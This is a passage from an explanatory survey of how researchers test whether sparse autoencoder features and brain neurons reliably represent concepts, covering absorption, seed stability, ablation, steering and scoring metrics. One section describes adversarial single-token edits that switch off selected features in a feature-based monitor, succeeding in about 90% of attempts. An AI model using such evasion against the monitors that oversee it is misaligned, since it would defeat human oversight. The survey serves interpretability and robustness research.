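| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 64–71% |
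| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 56–64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | mostly below 56% |

Depending on the list, 45% to 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. This range includes weak effects. With a $d$ of 0.2, a sample with inserted words has a 56% chance of activating the feature more than an unaltered one, compared with 50% if the words made no difference. Between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed a large effect, but in two older Gemma 2 models only 1–8% did.

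Token injection, which inserts words into a text to see whether a feature responds, is a fair test only for concepts that a single word cannot supply. The Halle Berry neuron's response to her written name was evidence that it represented her, because the name refers to her. Similarly, inserting "president" into a text would add some of the concept "political leaders". But inserting "therefore" into a web page does not make the page an example of reasoning, so a response to the insertion would be evidence against the label "reasoning".

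### Why sparsity may favour a recurring word

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why SAEs might prefer such words. They write the model's activity on a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction for a cue that recurs in many reasoning texts, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is the cue's strength. The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is spread evenly over $k-1 $ other directions, perpendicular to each other and to $\mathbf{v}_1$. The average squared length of $b\mathbf{g}$ is $b^2$ for any $k$.

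Suppose an SAE already has one feature for each of the $k$ directions, stored as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{W}$. It chooses the activations $z_i$ that minimise

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

Without the penalty $\lambda$, it would reproduce $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly. With the penalty, every activation shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any activation that was smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes zero. The cue is one large value, so it shrinks a little and survives. The varied part consists of many values of about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ each, and most of them fall below the threshold when $k$ is large. The theorem states that the expected squared strength that survives is at most

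$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

where $\phi(u)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $u$. This bound falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

For example, if $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the threshold is 0.2. The cue keeps an activation of 0.8, or 64% of its squared strength. If the varied part covers four directions, its typical value is 0.5 and it keeps about half of its squared strength. If it covers 100 directions, its typical value is 0.1 and it keeps about 1%. The team proves a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per input.

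The theorem shows that sparsity favours what is stable over what varies, but not that it favours words over meanings. If the model had one direction that was active in all reasoning, it would be as stable as "wait", and the SAE would keep it just as easily. The calculation assumes that no such direction exists. Ma and colleagues describe their model as intentionally simplified and use it to motivate the experiments.

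### Counterexamples written by a language model

About a quarter of the candidates did not respond to inserted words. The team examined up to 20 of these from each list, 248 in total, using Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro. The team gave Gemini the tokens and reasoning texts that activated the feature most, and Gemini hypothesized what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote five texts that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of those reasoning texts. The team measured the feature's activation on all ten. Gemini could repeat this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three false positives and three misses. It then classified the feature as genuine or not.

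None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 features the team examined in three other models. One feature that seemed to mark the start of a plan fired on "First, I need to" in descriptions of coring an apple and looking for a suitcase at an airport. Another fired when a writer planned a calculation in the first person, but not on a paraphrase with a calculation of how many days four erasers would last at one per day.

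In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues forced three top candidate features in Gemma-3-12B to twice their maximum activation. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 38% to 14%, 20% and 33%. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, though the largest fall, 24 percentage points, is not minimal. That fall is weak evidence about what the feature represents, because forcing any feature to such a high activation might disrupt the model.

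### Whether any feature could pass

A search for counterexamples may find them even when the feature is good. Suppose a feature misses 10% of Gemini's paraphrases and fires on 10% of its texts without reasoning. If Gemini writes 50 of each over ten rounds, the feature has an 89% chance of at least three misses and the same chance of at least three false positives. It would therefore probably fail, despite its fairly low error rates.

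The speed of the search suggests that most of the features were much worse than the imagined one. For the imagined feature, the probability of finding three errors of both kinds within two rounds is about 0.5%. Of the 153 features for which the team reports the length of the search, 75% reached this point within two rounds. The features evidently failed often on texts designed to make them fail, but counterexamples cannot show how often they fail on ordinary text.

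Borderline activations do not explain the result either, because they were not counted as errors. A text counted as a false positive only if it activated the feature to more than half of the maximum seen on reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted as a miss only if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. If the maximum is 40, a false positive needs an activation above 20, a miss needs one below 2, and an activation of 8 counts as neither.

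The greater difficulty is deciding what counts as reasoning. In one of Gemini's texts "without reasoning", a person works out which car tyre looks low and plans to add air, which many readers would call simple reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also seem to have lost the reasoning they were supposed to preserve. A plan for answering a question about AI ethics became a statement that the ethical risks are greatest during data collection. That statement gives a conclusion without the steps behind it, so a reasoning feature might correctly stay inactive. The eraser paraphrase is a better counterexample because it keeps the whole calculation.

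Gemini wrote the texts, decided whether they contained reasoning and gave the final verdict. Independent human judges could have checked the texts without knowing the activations. Ma and colleagues also did not run the search on a feature already known to track its concept, so it is unclear whether any feature would pass. The third condition may be too strict if it requires a feature to respond to every paraphrase. Most of the human neurons recorded in Buenos Aires would fail a similar standard, since only a minority responded to pictures of a person and to both the written and spoken name.

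Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, raised a similar objection to a test for a different interpretability method, showing that the test could reject explanations its own creators considered sound.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrast. Several features might still represent reasoning together, and a single feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. The team also examined only 100 candidates per list, from SAEs with at least 16,384 features. The selection method favours differences in style between worked solutions and web pages, so it could have missed a better feature. The study gives good reason to distrust "reasoning" labels based on contrast alone, but it does not show that SAEs have no reasoning features.

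### New texts that resemble a feature's own examples

Tian and colleagues looked for texts on which a feature should fire but doesn't. They had a language model imitate the texts that activate the feature, without trying to make the feature fail. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of these imitations on which it fires. They deliberately withheld the feature's label from the language model, because if a feature doesn't fire on texts written to match its label, that could mean either that the feature is unreliable or that the label is too broad.

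The people who rated the imitations did not know where each text came from, and they could clearly tell good matches from bad ones. They rated 96% of the texts that activated a feature as indistinguishable from its other examples or closely related to them, and all 16 texts written for a different feature as weakly related or unrelated. They rated only one of the 62 imitations that had failed to activate their feature as unrelated. The check was small, and at least one author was among the raters.

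Eight of the 1,347 highly interpretable features did not fire on any of the new texts. Three of these failures may have a simpler cause. The texts often began with the word that should have activated the feature, so a feature that depends on earlier words would have had nothing to respond to.

Sensitivity was only weakly correlated with the automatic interpretability score (0.24). A high score therefore gives little assurance that a feature is reliable.

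### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

Some misses follow a predictable pattern. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for a word's first letter, where the correct answer is always known. In an SAE for the small model Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 fired on "short" instead.

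Chanin and colleagues switched off feature 1085, the SAE's feature for "short", while the model named the word's first letter. This affected the answer far more than switching off any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model still represented the first letter, but the SAE had made it part of the feature for "short". The researchers call this feature absorption.

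The sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{t}$ its direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are perpendicular, so the model's activity on the word is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

| | Active features | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | $\mathbf{s}$ at 1 and $\mathbf{t}$ at 1 | 2 |
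| Absorption | $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t})/\sqrt{2}$ at $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

The SAE can reproduce the activity on "short" perfectly with two features or, through absorption, with one. Absorption has a lower penalty because it uses fewer features. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay inactive on "short", or the SAE would count the first letter twice.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. One concept was present in 25% of the inputs and three others in 5% each. When the four occurred independently, the SAE learned one correct feature for each. The team then made one of the rarer concepts occur only with the common one, just as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The feature for the common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed 20% of the inputs that contained the common concept. Its direction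 was still correct, so inspecting the direction would not have revealed the problem.

The team found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. In the public SAEs, no first-letter feature did as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's activity. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over its role. It also does not work in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

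First letters are an artificial example, but many concepts have subtypes. A feature for deception could stay inactive on bribery or forged documents if the SAE has separate features for those, and the texts that activate the deception feature most strongly would not show this.

### Larger SAEs and the number of active features

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger SAEs, as expected, since these have room for more specific features. They also found more absorption when fewer features can be active at once. The results of Tian and colleagues fit this pattern. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. It was slightly higher when more features were active. The decline with size appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested and remained after they adjusted for how often features fire.

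These averages cover only the features that the method keeps. It excluded 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest, so the average for all features could be quite different.

Image models show a related trend. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features with concepts that people had marked in images, and found that SAEs with more features can respond less appropriately when a specific attribute of an image changes.

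A newer experiment points to a different cause, the limit on the number of active features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained SAEs on the old language model GPT-2 with every combination of three sizes and three such limits. They then measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For relatively rare features, this share was 0.65 when 32 features could be active, 0.59 with 64 and 0.50 with 128. SAE size made almost no difference.

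The two studies therefore disagree about the effect of allowing more active features, perhaps because they test different activations. Tian and colleagues mostly imitate texts that activate a feature strongly. Huang and colleagues count every activation, even if the feature barely made it into the active set. Raising the limit admits more of these weak activations, which a small change can easily remove. In one of their examples, a feature ranked last of the 128 active features on the original sentence but 155th on the paraphrase, so it became inactive.

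Their data support this explanation. Among the activations closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. As in the surfboard example, a miss near the cutoff is weak evidence that the model no longer represents the concept.

Huang and colleagues then trained the SAE to keep features active across paraphrases. On texts they had not used to develop the method, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 0.47 to 0.56. The gain was small in a Qwen model and absent in Gemma-2-9B. They leave open whether the features that still become inactive when the text is paraphrased represent concepts a person would recognise.

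### Changing a single word

People may also try to evade a monitor that relies on SAE features. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much altering one token of a short text can change a feature's activation in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The researchers searched automatically for the most disruptive change. About 90% of attempts to switch off a selected feature succeeded.

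The models' own activity changed much less. The team trained linear probes to detect broad properties of the texts, such as whether a request was harmful or a headline was about business. After the changes, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in most cases by less than 2, so the models still represented these properties. However, the probes did not test for each feature's own concept. Some features may have stopped firing because their concept was no longer in the text, since one token can carry much of the meaning in a text of 5 to 30 tokens.

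In a test of ordinary rather than adversarial changes, a language model replaced one word with a synonym, and about 30% of the most active features dropped out of that group. But none of the individual features that Li and colleagues had selected switched off. They had chosen the most strongly active ones, which would be far from the cutoff that Huang and colleagues describe. A strongly active feature can therefore be reliable enough for studying ordinary text and still fail to detect text written to evade it.

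## Whether the single unit carries the concept: interventions, retraining and groups of units

Researchers have to change a unit's activity and measure the effect on the output to find out whether a system uses the unit, because response tests cannot show this. They also need to check that a single unit is the right thing to test, since a concept may depend on a group of units, or its feature may disappear when they retrain the SAE.

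### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by holding its activity at zero. Steering holds the activity at some other value, often a high one. For an SAE feature, both are the same operation. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activity at one layer, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction, the researcher replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (a - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

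and lets the model continue from there. Setting $a = 0$ ablates the feature, and setting $a$ to twice its usual maximum, for example, steers with it. Everything else in $\mathbf{x}$ stays the same, including the part that the SAE cannot reconstruct.

Ablation tests whether a certain output depends on the feature, while steering tests whether the feature is enough to change that output. Both tests can mislead. If several features carry the same information, ablating one may have little effect even though the model uses them all. Steering can push the model into states that never occur naturally, which may be why accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues steered with supposed reasoning features.

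To claim invariance, researchers must show that an intervention has the same effect in each form. Suppose a feature for plural subjects fires on 95% of plural sentences in both English and German, but ablating it lowers the probability of a plural verb from 0.90 to 0.40 in English and only from 0.90 to 0.88 in German. The feature passes the translation test, but the model depends heavily on it only in English. In German, something else seems to supply the information. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect separately in each form, as they do with misses. They should also check that unrelated outputs, such as verb tense, stay the same.

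### Changing grammar across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, came close to this design. They studied grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, using Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each concept and language, they trained a linear probe on the activity of the middle layer and found the 32 SAE features that most influenced the probe's output. For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

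The team then ablated features and measured how well the probes still worked. In Llama 3, ablating every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, which the team describes as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a fairly small set of features accounts for most of the effect. But the researchers trained the probes themselves and chose the features because the probes relied on them. The experiment therefore shows where the model's activity contains the grammatical information, but not that the model uses it.

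Brinkmann and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses such features, by steering one feature per concept while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Successful steering would, for instance, turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. They then gave the finished translation to the unmodified model and recorded whether the probe's output had changed. Steering a single feature was often enough to change the intended property, and it usually left the outputs of the probes for other properties unchanged. For some concepts, though, one feature was often not enough.

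The team also had to tune the steering strength for each concept and language, and some attempts produced degenerate text. The results therefore support the causal counterpart of preserved selectivity, which is that the feature pushes the translation in the same direction in several languages, but they do not show that the effect is equally large in each. The team also noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had much less effect on what the model wrote, which is a good reason not to rely on probes alone.

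*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports a similar result for word order, using activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. In one example, Llama 3 was translating "the green car" into French, where the noun comes first, and the researchers copied in activity from a run translating "the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first. Copying layer 14 changed the most likely next word from "voiture" (car) to "verte" (green). This follows Dutch word order, but the word is still French and still comes from the original phrase, "the green car". Copying layer 17 produced the Dutch word for green, and copying layer 19 the Dutch word for red.

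They then looked for individual attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, they found heads that changed the word order but had little influence on the choice of language. In a third model, mGPT, the head with the strongest influence on word order also affected the choice of language. The changes in probability were generally modest, so these heads probably only partly determine word order.

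### Selective neurons in image classifiers and in the brain

Before SAEs, intervention experiments had already cast doubt on the importance of selective units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit in an image classifier was, using

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

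where $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred class of image and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. The team ablated units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

Selective units mattered no more than unselective ones. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network. They tested selectivity only for whole classes and left open whether the result would hold for narrower features.

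Later studies complicated this conclusion. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews several of them. One found that ablating a selective unit can reduce accuracy for some classes and raise it for others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The affected class was not always the one the unit preferred. In another study, which ablated many units together, selectivity did seem to help. This suggests that single-unit ablations had missed an effect because other units carried the same information.

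Overall performance is also a poor measure of whether a network uses a unit for one concept. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, ablating a unit that is essential for recognising only one class would lower total accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. To test whether a "baseball" unit matters for recognising baseball, researchers should measure errors on that class.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problems of ablation by training networks with a penalty on selectivity. One network kept its accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2% when selectivity fell almost to zero. Another became more than 2% more accurate with less selectivity. The penalty did not simply move the selectivity from single units into combinations of them. Networks can therefore classify images without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the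 ones it has. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes more broadly that selectivity in single neurons may be misleading. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reported that ablating selective neurons does more damage early in training than later, so they may matter most while the network is learning.

None of the human studies described earlier changed the firing of a concept cell, so their evidence is correlational, even where the firing predicts behaviour. In the pronoun experiment, for example, closer attention to the sentence could have caused both the strong firing and the correct answer. Silencing one neuron would probably reveal little. If a picture activates about five million neurons, as Waydo and colleagues estimated, losing one should make almost no difference to whether a patient recognises Jennifer Aniston. A useful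 intervention would have to change many of the neurons that respond to one person without affecting neighbouring neurons.

### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE feature, unlike a brain neuron, exists only because someone trained an SAE, and another training run may not produce it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

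A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

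Many, but not all, of the features found in only one SAE were hard to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. An accurate label therefore does not show that a second training run would find the same feature.

The share of features that SAEs have in common depends on their type and size. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation found over 90% agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared, which averaged about 75%. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none.

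Removing the stable features, the ones that kept reappearing, did much more damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues made the unstable set four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also responded more often to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. This suggests that features with labels such as "political leaders" are more likely to be stable, though any particular one could still be unstable.

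The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same part of the model's activity space in every run. The SAEs seem to divide the same region into different features.

### Larger SAEs and "the feature for X"

Changing the size of an SAE also changes its features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). They tested completeness by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Others made the reconstruction worse, because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had.

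To test whether features were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's features. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". As with absorption, the sparsity penalty favours such combinations, because a single "blue square" feature incurs a smaller penalty than separate features for "blue" and "square". They recommend choosing the SAE size that suits the task, since their results suggest that a larger SAE will not necessarily come closer to a correct set of units.

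A label and a list of examples do not show that a feature is the only one for Einstein, that another training run would find it, or that it stands for Einstein rather than for a bundle of simpler properties. The phrase "the feature for Einstein" suggests all three, so "a feature for Einstein in this SAE" is safer. Researchers who want to make a claim about the model should look for a counterpart in at least one other SAE and repeat the translation and rewording tests on it.

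### Whether an ablation carries over to another SAE

Two features can point in the same direction and still fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what features do instead of only where they point. The study covered two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a feature from one SAE, then ablated its closest partner from an SAE with a different random start, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change caused by the original feature and $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$ the change caused by its partner, the error is

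$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2},$$

added up over 500 images. A pair passed if the error was 0.25 or less, which allows the two changes to differ by up to half the size of the original one.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
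| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed, so the successes are not due to chance. But even closely matched pairs sometimes failed. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with a cosine above 0.7 for both their directions and their encoder weights failed. The SAEs for this layer had about 550 features active at a time, far more than most SAEs for language models, which may partly explain the low pass rate.

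A second formula shows why similar directions are not enough. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the error between the two features' contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

$c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $r$ is the ratio of the features' overall activation, and $\rho$ measures how closely their activations agree from one part of an image to another. If the directions are identical and the features are equally active, then $c = r = 1$ and the error is $2(1-\rho)$, which is 0.25 or less only if $\rho$ is at least 0.875. Studies that match features by direction alone, with a threshold of 0.7, do not test whether $\rho$ is this high.

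Feature splitting, where the other SAE divides one feature into several, does not explain most of the failures. Li tested this by building replacements from a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features, and these passed only slightly more often than the single partners. Li could not tell whether a feature that passes keeps its name in the other SAE, because the available image annotations named too few features. The study used no language models, so the shares for a feature like "political leaders" remain unknown.

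### Testing a group of units in new conditions

A system might represent a concept reliably even if no single unit does. To test a group, researchers can train a decoder to read the concept from the units' combined activity. If they train it on examples from every condition, success is weak evidence that the group represents the concept, because with enough units a decoder can often separate almost any sets of conditions, including arbitrary ones. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, use a harder test called cross-condition generalization. They train the decoder on some conditions and test it on others left out of training.

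The invented example below has four conditions, with each of two subjects presented in two languages. Each cell gives the activity of unit 1 and unit 2.

| Condition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| English, about political leaders | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| English, about other things | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Serbian, about political leaders | 6, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Serbian, about other things | 4, 2 | 7, 5 |

A decoder trained on the two English conditions draws the boundary halfway between them, so it classifies a text as being about political leaders if the two activities add up to more than 8. In group A, the activities for the Serbian texts add up to 10 for leaders and 6 for other subjects, so the decoder classifies both correctly. In group B, they add up to 5 and 12, so it gets both wrong. Training on Serbian and testing on English gives the same results for each group.

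A decoder trained on all four conditions would hide this difference. For group B, it could classify all four correctly with the rule that three times unit 2 minus unit 1 must exceed 12. Group B therefore contains the information, but arranged differently for each language.

In group A, no threshold on either unit alone separates texts about political leaders from other texts in both English and Serbian. Unit 1 has an activity of 4 both for English texts about leaders and for Serbian texts about other things, and unit 2 has a similar overlap. A threshold on the sum of their activities works in both languages, so a researcher who tested the units one by one would wrongly conclude that the system does not represent the concept across languages.

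Bernardi's team found arrangements that pass this test in monkeys. On each trial, the animals saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Some correct answers earned a reward. Every 50–70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. After seeing the rules change for one image, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had inferred the change. Groups of neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas represented which set of rules applied, in a form that carried over to new conditions. Neurons that responded to only one aspect of the task were rare.

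Courellis and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons*, recorded single neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex of neurosurgical patients performing an inference task. As the patients learned to make the inference, the hippocampal neurons as a group came to represent the task's hidden structure in this abstract form. The researchers conclude in *The shape of our thoughts* that the hippocampus is important for quickly acquiring and using abstract knowledge. The recordings fit that conclusion, but they too are correlational.

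The hippocampus also contains concept cells, so it seems to use both kinds of representation, which may serve different purposes. Some neurons can respond to a particular familiar person, whereas a rule that a patient has just worked out may exist only in the combined activity of neurons that also respond to other things. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes such mixed neurons in people playing a chase game, where the neurons responded to combinations of the player's position, the positions of prey and predators, and the direction of gaze.

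Learning can also change single neurons and groups together. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that a neuron's context preference in one set of stimuli initially did not predict its preference in a second set. After learning, the two preferences had a correlation of 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other. That correlation is fairly weak, so many of the neurons would still fail if tested individually.

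The contrast between single units and groups is less sharp in AI models, because an SAE feature is computed from a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer. One feature could therefore do the job of the sum in group A. The question is then whether the concept needs one feature or several.

### Concepts on a curve and atomic features

Some concepts do not fit a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activity in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. The values of each concept lay along a curve or curved surface (a manifold). When the researchers moved the model's activity from the centre of the Wednesday activity towards that of Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so it appears to use the curve.

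An SAE can represent a circle of days with a small fixed group of features that together describe the whole circle, or with features that each cover a short stretch of it, such as Tuesday to Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, dividing some stretches too finely and covering others several times over. Each of these features would miss most days, so none would be a feature for "day of the week".

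They argue that this explains why SAEs differ between training runs, since a circle can be cut into stretches in many equally good ways. It would also explain why steering with one feature often fails. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, adding the full direction for Thursday to the activity for Wednesday gives a point whose direction is halfway between the two days, but which is 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. Such a point does not normally occur in the model's activity.

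The first explanation fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features share a common region. But those features mostly responded to rare fragments of text, which don't obviously lie along a smooth curve. It is also unclear whether a concept such as Jennifer Aniston or the Golden Gate Bridge varies along a curve, so the argument may apply to only some labels.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about single features. They assume that a model builds each representation from a small selection of basic features, and they prove that under certain conditions this set of features is unique. SAEs should then learn the most common features first and add rarer ones as they get larger. The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE will also appear in every larger one, contrary to the view that features keep splitting.

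To test this, the team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a counterpart in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that does not use sparsity.

Peng and colleagues also suggest why some features split. In one small SAE, a single feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots in *Transformers*. In the largest SAE, separate features covered these meanings. General features could also recover as SAEs grew. One for words starting with "a" became less reliable at first, then improved at the largest sizes. This improvement seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in larger SAEs. However,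 Peng's team had also let more features be active at once in the larger SAEs, and the initial decline disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed the same number.

These results weaken the claim that SAE features are arbitrary, but they do not establish that the shared features are atomic. About 30% of the features in the smaller SAEs did not persist, and the matching used the 0.7 threshold that proved insufficient in Li's study. The team compared directions and activations but did not ablate matched features to see whether they had the same effect. Both theories could be partly right, with single features for some concepts and curves for others.

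### Why single units are still worth testing

Groups can represent concepts that single units don't, but single units have practical advantages. Once researchers have an SAE, computing one feature takes a single weighted sum and a threshold for each word fragment, which is very little computation compared with running the model. A linear probe takes equally little computation to run, but training it requires labelled examples, whereas an SAE feature can turn up without anyone having looked for its concept. In brain research, recording one neuron is often all that is possible, since a microwire usually picks up only a handful.

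A claim about a single unit is also easy to refute. For example, a few dozen Serbian sentences can be enough to disprove the claim that feature 500 fires on political leaders in every language. A claim about a group of features is much harder to disprove, because after each failure its defender can add a feature or adjust the weights. Cross-condition generalization removes this freedom by fixing the decoder before the test. If no single unit passes, researchers can therefore still make a testable claim about a group, as long as they choose its members and weights before they look at the new language or modality.

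## Scoring a unit: measures, sample sizes and a worked example

A few dozen sentences can refute a label, but saying how good a label is requires a score, and two common scores can give opposite verdicts on the same unit. Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision is the share of the unit's responses that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false positives}}$$

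F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A unit with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02 has an F1 of 0.04, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.51.

Two other measures use the strength of the response and need no threshold. One is the area under the ROC curve, which was used to study the Jennifer Aniston neuron. The other is the difference of means, the average response to inputs with the concept minus the average response to inputs without it.

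### When the concept is rare

Suppose a unit has a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept, and the unit fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 inputs. Only 95 of its 1,094 responses are correct, a precision of about 9%.

Other measures hide this. If the unit is either on or off, its ROC area is 0.97. It classifies 99.0% of all inputs correctly, but a unit that never fires would be right on 99.9%. Its F1 is 0.16 on these inputs and 0.97 on a test set in which half of the items contain the concept, so F1 and precision are hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how common the concept was. The hit rate and false-positive rate don't depend on how common the concept is, so a researcher can measure both on a convenient test set and then calculate the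 precision for the text that the unit will monitor. For half of this unit's responses to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, put invariance and selectivity into a single ratio. They took the inputs that activated a unit most, altered each one slightly and measured $L$, the share of altered versions on which the unit still fired. They then divided it by $G$, the share of random inputs on which the unit fired:

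$$S = \frac{L}{G}$$

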